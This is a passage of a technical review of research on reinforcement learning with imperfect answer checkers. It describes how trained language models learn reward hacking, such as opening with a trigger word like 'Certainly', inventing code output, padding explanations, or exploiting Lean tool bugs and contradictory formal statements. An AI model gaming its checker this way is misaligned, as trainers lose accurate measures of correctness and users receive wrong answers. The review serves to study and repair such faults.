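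A KL penalty gives a different prediction for the same start. If the penalty has weight β and training reaches the exact optimum, each response's probability is its original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. Correct responses and accepted errors have the same reward, so both grow by the same factor and the hacked share doesn't change. *Wrong the Same Way* describes RLVR at this optimum as a filter, because it removes rejected responses and keeps the mix of accepted ones the same. With a very small β, policy A would end at 20% correct and 80% accepted errors, so its correctness would quadruple instead of disappearing. Actual training takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, so we have no reason to expect it to reach this result.

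Even a pure filter can raise the overall hacked share across many questions. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of the responses to an easy question, all of them correct, and 10% of the responses to a hard one, all of them wrong. The overall hacked share is 10%. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both, the overall share rises to 50%, although the mix of accepted responses has not changed on either question. Average correctness also rises, from 45% to 50%. To tell whether the policy is learning to hack, a trainer should therefore compare each question's hacked share before and after training.

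These equations leave out clipping, sampling noise and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed studies up to September 2026, say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under GRPO's group-based advantages.

### What changes when questions share parameters

A language model's responses do not have independent logits, because the same parameters produce the answers to every question. An update on one question therefore changes the answers to others, which can move the threshold above or below one half.

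Moya and colleagues simulated a task with eight questions and 16 responses of each kind per question. All the questions shared the same parameters, of which there were only four. Correct responses and accepted errors differed mainly in one feature, and by the same amount on every question. At the start of training, the hack bias was 4q and the leakage was −1, so the hacked share would grow from any starting value above 25%.

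They tried three starting values for the hacked share, each with two thirds of responses accepted. When the share started at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. When it started at 30%, it grew, and correctness improved at first but later declined. When it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout. The independent-logit model would have predicted that the share would shrink in the run that started at 30%.

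They then kept the share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness began to fall almost immediately when the initial leakage was +1, but rose over the whole plotted range when it was −3. The rejected responses matter because training moves the policy away from them, which may take it towards correct answers or towards wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Sharing also means that a wrong answer can pass on some questions and fail on others. Suppose the policy is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on every question, the checker accepts it on a fraction u of them, and the average pass rate is V everywhere. Before any division by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. Averaged over the questions, this is

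u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

so the combined update makes the answer more likely only if u is greater than V. A wrong answer that passes on 40% of questions would become more common while the policy's pass rate is 30%, and less common once the rate reaches 60%. *Wrong the Same Way* derives a more general version, which weights each question by how likely the policy is to give the answer there and by how strongly the questions affect each other.

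It tests the idea on a transformer small enough to compute every probability exactly. The network learned 64 single-digit multiplications, with 100 possible answers to each. For every question, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, so the number of accepted errors stayed fixed while the number of questions sharing the same wrong answer varied. The hacked share started at about 13%. It fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one question, and rose to 16% when a single wrong answer passed on all 64. Final accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. When every question had its own separate parameters, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

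Training suppresses isolated errors more clearly than it increases universal ones. When the checker accepted one wrong answer everywhere, the ten runs ended with hacked shares from 2% to 56%, and the median of 11% was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, the share grew in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Whether the hacked share rises or falls therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on how widely the checker accepts an error.

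The training signal from other questions also helps explain why listing train names spread and Zhang's bugs did not. No puzzle penalized the lists, but a bug that passed one task's tests would have had a negative advantage on any task with better tests.

### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that a trainer cannot tell from the training record alone whether any accepted response is wrong, even if the record includes every question, rollout, verdict, parameter and gradient.

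Two versions of a training run could have the same random seed and the same checker verdicts, even if every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Since training uses no other information about correctness, the rollouts, updates and records would also be identical. An alarm that depends only on the record would then go off in both versions or in neither, so its chance of detecting hacking equals its chance of a false alarm. More data from the same checker would not help, because the two records would still be identical.

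Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not reveal which ones. Any assignment of correct and wrong labels to the accepted responses is consistent with the record, and so is the assignment that reverses every label. A monitor's verdict on each response is right under one of these two assignments and wrong under the other, so under at least one of them the monitor errs on at least half the responses.

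The swap also means that no rule using only the training record can guarantee an update that makes accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. If an update achieves this under one assignment, it makes correct responses less likely under the swapped one.

Moya and colleagues show that a KL penalty limits how far the probability of incorrect responses that the checker accepts can move from its value in the reference model, but not whether it rises or falls. If training has already made correct responses more common than in the reference model, the penalty makes the policy worse by pulling it back towards that model.

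Under their strict premise, the proofs rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible assignment of correctness, but they do not imply that every monitor fails in practice. A reader can tell that "Thought Process:" does not answer the question, but that judgement uses knowledge of the task, which the checker's verdicts do not contain. Similarly, Huang and colleagues needed GPT-4o to see that their reward no longer matched correctness, and Helff and colleagues needed a second check with renamed trains. A smooth reward curve is no evidence against hacking, and detecting it requires an outside source of information about correctness, such as an audit of sampled responses.

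### Compilers and proof checkers

For programs, a sound compiler cannot guarantee that p_H is zero, because the tests decide what passes, as with the Fibonacci function that returns 55 for almost every input. The argument from compilers and proof checkers in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* implies that p_H is zero and the average reward equals correctness, so it does not hold for programs.

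Proof checkers are a much stronger case, because a proof covers every input at once. In Lean, a widely used proof language, a small core program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. The kernel does not check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) therefore treats this as a separate question, and describes comparing the riskiest formal statements with the intended mathematics by hand.

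Translation errors are common enough to matter. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic tests on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The tests raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 for which a machine could certify a fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or contradictory assumptions. The variants overlap and many warnings may be harmless, so these numbers are not an error rate.

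Some faults make a problem easier than intended. One formal statement required only a proof of an inequality, although the original problem also required finding when the two sides are equal. Others come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and division by zero as 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean.

Contradictory assumptions are the most serious fault, because anything can be proved from them. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerned the smallest period of a sequence. Its formal version assumed that no smaller number was a period, but the definition it used always counts 0 as a period. The assumptions could never all hold, so a solver could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, but accepting it would still be an error if the goal was to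 solve the original problem.

Such contradictions can be hard to see. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The statement looked faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language, but reviewers of the proof found that two of the statement's assumptions could not both be true. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other.

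*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a search for similar faults in a research project. The team had taken some results from the literature, and an AI agent spent several hours trying either to refute one of them or to use them to prove a stronger theorem than the team thought possible. It could not prove the stronger theorem, but it found two wrong claims. One was an error in the published mathematics that the team had translated correctly, and the other was a mistranslation. The team quickly fixed both, and later replaced the borrowed results one by one with formal proofs.

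The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the apply? command could make a proof appear to succeed although the kernel had never checked it in the normal way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, to this bug. The native_decide command relies on the compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The three proofs show that a trained model can produce such output, but not that training made it more common.

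A proof checker still greatly reduces the number of accepted errors. If the formal statement is correct and the software is sound, no opening phrase or lone brace will pass. The remaining faults also tend to be specific to particular problems, so a policy that looked for contradictions in every problem would find them in only a few and fail on the rest. Because the policy uses the same parameters for all problems, training should usually discourage that habit.

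This protection is weaker if a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, because training can then reward it for translating the problem into a statement that is easier to prove. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so more than 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

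## What happens when errors are planted in the checker

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows how many accepted answers are wrong until someone audits them. Researchers can avoid this problem by corrupting an exact checker's verdicts in a known way. They train a policy on the corrupted reward, then use the exact checker to measure what the policy has learned.

### Flipping verdicts at random

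Rad and colleagues tested their theory that the sign of J, which is 1 minus the sum of the checker's two error rates, determines whether a policy learns. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Python problems for two epochs and flipped the checker's verdicts at different rates. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The theory also predicts that every positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, but a real run stops long before that. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with exact rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

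GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why false positives do more harm than false negatives. Suppose 15% of rollouts are correct, the false positive rate is 0.1 and the false negative rate is 0.6. The checker then accepts 14.5% of rollouts, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.35. Swapping the two error rates raises the acceptance rate to 64.5% and the standard deviation to 0.48. J, which is 1 minus the sum of the error rates, is 0.3 in both cases, but the learning signal is 36% stronger in the first. For a policy that already solves 85% of problems, false negatives would do more harm.

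Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a policy can learn mathematics despite very noisy rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with exact rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. But Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

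Lv and colleagues suspected that wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the policy for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined because responses became too long. The policy kept returning to earlier steps from new angles until it hit the token cap. In one example, it did this after it had already found the correct answer. Training included Yeo and colleagues' repetition penalty, but the penalty didn't prevent this because the angle kept changing.

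### Why it matters what gets flipped

Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards for a question together. They argued that flipping rewards one response at a time would merely slow learning, with little effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of noise and found the opposite. They used MBPP, the collection of short Python tasks that Zhang also used, and sampled 16 programs per task. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. The table gives each model's best score on held-out tasks with a flip rate of 10%:

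| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (exact tests) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping the checker's verdicts for a whole group of programs lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while flipping them for single programs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

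GRPO's comparison of rollouts within a group can explain the difference, but J cannot, because it is the same for all four kinds of noise. In the prime-number example, the correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and the three wrong ones have −0.58 each. Reversing all four rewards changes only the signs, giving −1.73 and 0.58. If this happens 10% of the time, each average advantage is 80% of its correct value, so their proportions are unchanged.

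When successes are rare, flipping individual verdicts does more damage than flipping whole groups. Suppose one program in a group of 16 is correct and rewards are pass or fail. With an exact checker, the correct program's advantage is 4.13 higher than the others'. Flipping every verdict in 10% of groups leaves 80% of this gap on average, but flipping 10% of individual verdicts leaves only about 59%. The individual flips make the checker accept an average of 1.5 wrong programs per group, so the correct one stands out less.

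Flipping individual verdicts also affects groups in which every program deserves the same verdict. If all 16 programs are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, so the group contributes nothing to the update. If verdicts are flipped individually instead, there is an 81% chance that at least one changes. If exactly one does, that correct program receives an advantage of −3.87. These errors cancel over many groups, but they make each update noisier.

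Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B. Late in training, the average score stayed within 1 point of the exact-reward runs at rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40%, the best score was 8 points lower, and at 50% it was 30 points lower. The 95% confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points, so the true loss at that rate could be larger than 1 point. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a task came up, whereas a real checker tends to repeat the same mistake on the same task.

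### Planting a trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted errors that a policy could learn to cause. Their questions asked for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can generate in unlimited numbers and check exactly. They set the difficulty so that untrained models answered about 20% correctly. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with each version of the checker, and tested them on 500 new questions:

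| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
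| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Each row is a separate run, so the gap between 85.6% and 0.6% does not show a decline during training. The "python" run ended at 0.6%, which is still far worse than Qwen did before training.

The two words had different effects because they came with different ways of answering. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. It stopped improving because nearly everything it wrote passed. When Egashira and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, at least one was correct on 90.0% of questions, almost the same as the 91.0% for exact rewards. With "python", training rewarded the policy for abandoning the arithmetic. It wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output.

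False negatives were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. When the checker rejected every response in English, almost no correct answer passed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept writing English but added repeated words that kept the language detector from recognizing it. After this delay, both models improved at arithmetic.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much the errors harmed training. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepts approximate answers and made it accept only those on one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range may teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate, whereas a two-sided range has the true value in the middle.

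Another planted error made the checker accept any response of a certain length. This was hard for the policy to exploit, and in most runs the checker accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training. The policy exploited the error most when the accepted length was around 300 tokens, which is the length responses settle at under exact rewards anyway.

### Which triggers spread

Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to predict the outcome. They sample responses from the untrained model, compute each response's advantage with the exact checker, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means responses with the trigger are correct more often than other responses to the same question.

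They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that tend to appear in correct responses become more common as those responses do, and accuracy levels off once almost everything passes. Phrases that tend to appear in poor responses lead to collapse if they are common, but die out harmlessly if they are rare. In one collapse, the policy learned to repeat the prompt, which contains "reason step by", instead of answering.

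Gupta and Joshi summarize this as the conditional advantage times the initial frequency, but this product does not match the order of the outcomes. It is slightly negative for "let me verify", which ended with the best accuracy, and positive for the two phrases that levelled off. Egashira and colleagues treat the two quantities as separate factors, which fits the results better.

Moya and colleagues' hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong, may explain why frequency matters so much for the harmful phrases. OLMo initially answers about 16% of questions correctly, so the hacked share would start at roughly a quarter for "let me verify" and just over 40% for "reason step by". The share shrank in the first case and grew in the second, so the threshold above which it grows probably lies between those two values. That threshold was one half in Moya and colleagues' simplest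 model and 25% in their simulation with shared parameters.

A trigger also has to earn the reward often enough for policies to exploit it. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the policies did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with an exact checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to too low a conditional advantage, but that quantity comes from the exact checker and does not depend on how often the trigger earns the reward.

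Comparing expected rewards explains this better. Once a policy answers more than half of the questions correctly, solving them earns more reward than using the trigger. Qwen can reach that point quickly, since lowering its sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3% before any training. When the trigger was rewarded 80% of the time, the break-even accuracy was much higher. Qwen's accuracy then fell at first and began to recover only after about step 100.

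The result also depends on the starting model. A Qwen2.5 model already tuned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were exact. For the base models, the main pattern held across three random seeds, other versions of GRPO and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo.

### Lenient and strict checkers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in a checker that grades explanations. The model sees a request that a security policy has allowed or blocked, described by ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. It must name the features that decided the outcome. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The exact reward therefore measures whether the model names the right features and avoids irrelevant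 ones.

They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters until it scored 0.731, then trained it for 150 steps with the exact checker or with one of seven degraded ones. Two scores mean two runs:

| Checker | Fault | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the rest guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
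| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Noisy reading | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | A language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The policy learned to pad its answers with irrelevant features when these were not penalized. In one example, it cited eight features when three decided the outcome. In one of the two runs, the sufficiency checker scored the held-out explanations at 0.940, while their true score was 0.667. The explanations shortened from about 65 words to 57 over the same period, so a trainer who watched only response length would have missed the padding.

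Under outcome-only checking, 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal because every rollout in each group reached the right decision. Outdated and coarse checkers did little harm because they still ranked most explanations correctly, and GRPO depends on the ranking within a group.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured damage as the true score lost relative to training with the exact checker. They fitted the formula

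damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the probability that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps with a learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, for example, a lenient checker would cost 0.22 and a strict one 0.09. They suggest that a lenient checker gives the policy something to aim for, while a strict one wastes signal by marking down good work.

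The ratio of 2.3 comes from only 13 runs, and its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 7.3. Repeating the experiment with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The loss from the sufficiency checker was between 0.02 and 0.10 in the repeat runs, compared with 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the gap. The evidence supports the claim that lenient errors are worse, but it does not establish how much worse.

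### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

A wrong answer key is another kind of checker error, distinct from random errors and from triggers that work everywhere. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied keys made from a model's own wrong answers. Shao and colleagues had earlier reported that training on such keys lowered MATH-500 scores by less than 5 points. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were correct. They then checked the full set with GPT-5 models, removed 16.4% of the data, and kept 12,769 questions with wrong keys.

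They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these questions and compared it with the same model trained on correct keys. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. The model did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Its responses were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME, against 1,343 for the model trained on correct keys.

Unlike random flips, such a key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. If the key to the prime-number question is 75, the answer a model gets when it forgets the prime number 2, the rollout ending in 75 always gets an advantage of 1.73 and the one ending in 77 gets −0.58. With random flips at a rate below one half, training would favour 77 on most visits to the question. The model also produces 75 often, because the key matches a mistake it already makes. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the average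 reward during training was 149% higher on wrong keys than on correct ones.

Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time, so their errors mostly averaged out, while errors in an answer key persist. This difference accounts for much of the apparent conflict between a checker that is "good enough" and data that is "destructive". The results are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. When 10% of the keys were wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points, compared with less than 1 point for whole-group flips at the same rate. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

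In real datasets, far more than 10% of the answer keys can be wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a collection of requests to translate into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original versions were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

The other reassuring title, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, concerns rubric judges, and "cheap" there refers to price rather than accuracy. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with up to 12 different judges, then had three frontier models grade the results. Policies trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as judge scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost about 99% less than grading with the frontier models. However, they picked this judge after seeing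 the results, which biases the comparison in its favor.

Agreement with the frontier models helped to identify very weak judges but not to rank the rest. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score (F1) of 0.76 and trained one of the best policies. Qwen3 8B had about the same score, but a Qwen3 8B policy trained with it as the judge ended up worse than before training. A judge that is the same model as the policy may mark the policy's own mistakes as correct, much as Zhu and Kang's keys did. The experiment did not test this explanation.

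Replacing the unit tests with model judges also hurt training in the MBPP experiment. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, but training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 0.704. Plesner and colleagues saw the true score of the policy trained with the smaller judge decline after an early peak, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but a larger share of the outputs the smaller one accepted were wrong. The experiment included only one run with each judge.

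### When random rewards raise scores

If the reward is random, J is zero and the policy should learn nothing. But Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, and by 29.1 points with correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. They describe three competing explanations.

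Shao and colleagues' explanation is that clipping strengthens habits the model already has. With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, clipping stops an increase only when a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to at most 1, a ratio of 1.11, so clipping never stops its increase, but it does stop a decrease once the probability falls below 0.72. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier, even if random rewards push them up and down equally often. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this would favour a habit of reasoning in code, which works well on these problems.

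*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of the text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains, so random rewards may have helped the model recall answers.

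The third explanation is that strong models can improve under random rewards for more general reasons. Its supporters calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers some support, since incorrect or random rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, but not on the others. Llama rarely wrote code on those two tasks, so a habit of reasoning in code cannot explain its gains.

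Zhu and Kang used random numbers as answer keys, and their model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. Unlike a reward decided by coin toss, which doesn't depend on the answer, a random key rewards a response that happens to match it. If only one response in a group of 16 matches, it gets an advantage of 3.87, which may teach the policy to guess.

### A narrow range of models and tasks

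Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Some also test other models, as Egashira and colleagues did with OLMo, but much of what researchers believe about noise tolerance could be specific to Qwen. Lv and colleagues' Llama model was far less tolerant of flipped rewards. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model.

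Most of the tasks are mathematical, and contamination casts doubt on any result that relies on Qwen2.5-Math and older benchmarks. Egashira and colleagues avoided this by generating new arithmetic problems, and Zhu and Kang included competition problems published after their model's release. Zhu and Kang's database experiments also used models of up to 685 billion parameters, while the trained policies in the survey rarely exceed 32 billion.

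Hardly any studies cover longer tasks. Up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers that grade agents, but no study that measured the effects of those checkers' errors by training an agent.

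## Repairing the checker and correcting its errors

Trainers can repair the training data, repair the checker, or change how the policy learns from the checker's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers have tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. A method that works against random errors may therefore fail when the policy can learn what triggers an error.

### Questions, tests and training examples

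Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in unexpected notation. *DAPO* avoided this by having a language model rewrite each question so that its answer is a whole number. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c. A solver who finds (1 + √5)/2 therefore answers 8, which any matcher can parse. The resulting dataset has about 17,000 questions.

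DAPO's comparison of its techniques leaves out this conversion, so we don't know how much it helped. The conversion can also create false positives, because different expressions can have the same sum. A solver that wrongly arrives at (2 + √5)/1 also answers 8 and earns the full reward.

For programs, the equivalent repair is to strengthen the weakest tests. Zhang found them before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward faulty programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these false positives. The audit takes little compute, but it requires a stronger set of tests for comparison, which these tasks already had. Zhang's models did almost as well on new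 tasks after training on the weak tests, so the repair mainly makes the reward more accurate.

Tests added to repair a checker can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. These tests replaced false positives with false negatives. A more careful procedure, which tested repairs in a software container, fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. In Thaman's benchmark of tool-using agents, hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

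Some hacks come from imitation data. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, some student models learned to hack even when only 1.2% of the responses they imitated contained hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that selecting the responses by true success, instead of by whether they passed the check, removed the inherited hacking. This selection requires a trusted measure of success only once, on a fixed set of responses, but it cannot stop a policy from discovering a hack on its own.

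### A second checker for rejected responses

Since matchers in mathematics rarely accept wrong answers, many trainers keep the matcher and add a model that rechecks only the responses the matcher rejects. One such model, TinyV, has 1.5 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report that its developers examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Using TinyV during training raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step 6% slower.

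Huang and colleagues tried the same design with Math-Verify and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, without fine-tuning the model for checking. The policy trained with both checkers averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the policy trained with Math-Verify alone, and training took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where Math-Verify accepts fewer than half of the correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

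Results with xVerify, the checker that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, are mixed. When its developers used it as a reward, the policy scored only 0.8 points higher than with Math-Verify. In Huang and colleagues' run, the policy trained with xVerify reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% with Math-Verify alone and 20.4% with Math-Verify and the distilled model.

Larger models can check answers that matchers handle badly. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built 248,000 training problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and human labelers found that o3 was right in 94% of them. This sample leaves out cases where both were wrong, and it does not test deliberate exploits.

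Training worked best with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. Four models trained with it on problems with complicated answers improved by about 7 to 18 points on a benchmark with the same types of answers. They also improved by 7.5 to 17.5 points on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number, so training on complicated answers did not hurt performance on simple ones. These gains are relative to the models before training, so they include the effects of both the new problems and the checker.

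A second model can also rank responses without overruling the matcher. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), Tao, Kulikov and colleagues sort the responses by the matcher's verdict and then use a reward model to score them within each set. Let s run from 0 for the lowest score in a set to 1 for the highest. The reward is

- −α + 2αs for a response that the matcher rejects
- 1 − β + 2βs for a response that it accepts

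With α = β = 0.1, rejected responses earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so the reward model can never raise a rejected response above an accepted one. On problems whose answers are hard to check, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 66.3 with this method, 57.1 with the matcher alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

The matcher does not provide this protection when it rejects every answer in a group. The reward model then determines the ranking, and if the trainer divides by the standard deviation, α cancels and the advantages are as large as in any other group. The policy can also gain the most from exploiting the reward model's errors on these questions. The reward model that Tao and colleagues used accepted 46.4% of wrong answers to hard-to-check problems at its most lenient setting.

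Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with a process reward model, which scores individual steps of the reasoning, are somewhat reassuring. When the process reward model supplied the whole reward, the policy learned to exploit it, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. Gupta and Joshi report that this hacking did not occur when the process reward model was used only for groups in which every rollout had failed.

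### Why more accurate checkers helped so little

On the DeepScaleR questions, Math-Verify accepts 94% of correct responses, which leaves a second checker only 60 in every 1,000 to recover. Huang and colleagues found that the distilled model recovered 50% of the correct responses that Math-Verify had missed, and their fine-tuned version 58%. At those rates, Math-Verify and the distilled model would together accept 970 of the 1,000, and using the fine-tuned version instead would raise that to 975. The eight-point improvement from fine-tuning changes the policy's reward on only about half a percent of correct responses.

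The remaining false negatives often do limited damage, because random ones mostly delay learning and a policy can learn to avoid those that depend on format. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to put their answers in a box because Math-Verify searched for one. Recall measured on another model's responses would not reflect this adaptation.

Consulting a second checker can also introduce false positives, because it checks every wrong response that the matcher has rejected. On hard questions, that can be the whole group. Suppose the second checker accepts 2% of wrong responses at random. In a group of eight wrong responses, it has about a 15% chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. With the matcher alone, all eight would have an advantage of zero.

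How often the second checker accepts wrong answers therefore matters, but the TinyV paper does not report it. The policy that learned to exploit Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker peaked at 55.6%, below the 57.3% reached with the original checker, which was less accurate.

Accuracy on fixed data can still rule out bad judges. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

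### Closing known loopholes

An obvious way to repair a judge is to retrain it on the responses that fool it. Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned their judge on the strings their search had found, then repeated the ten training runs. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. None of the eight runs that had collapsed on the two datasets collapsed with the fine-tuned judge.

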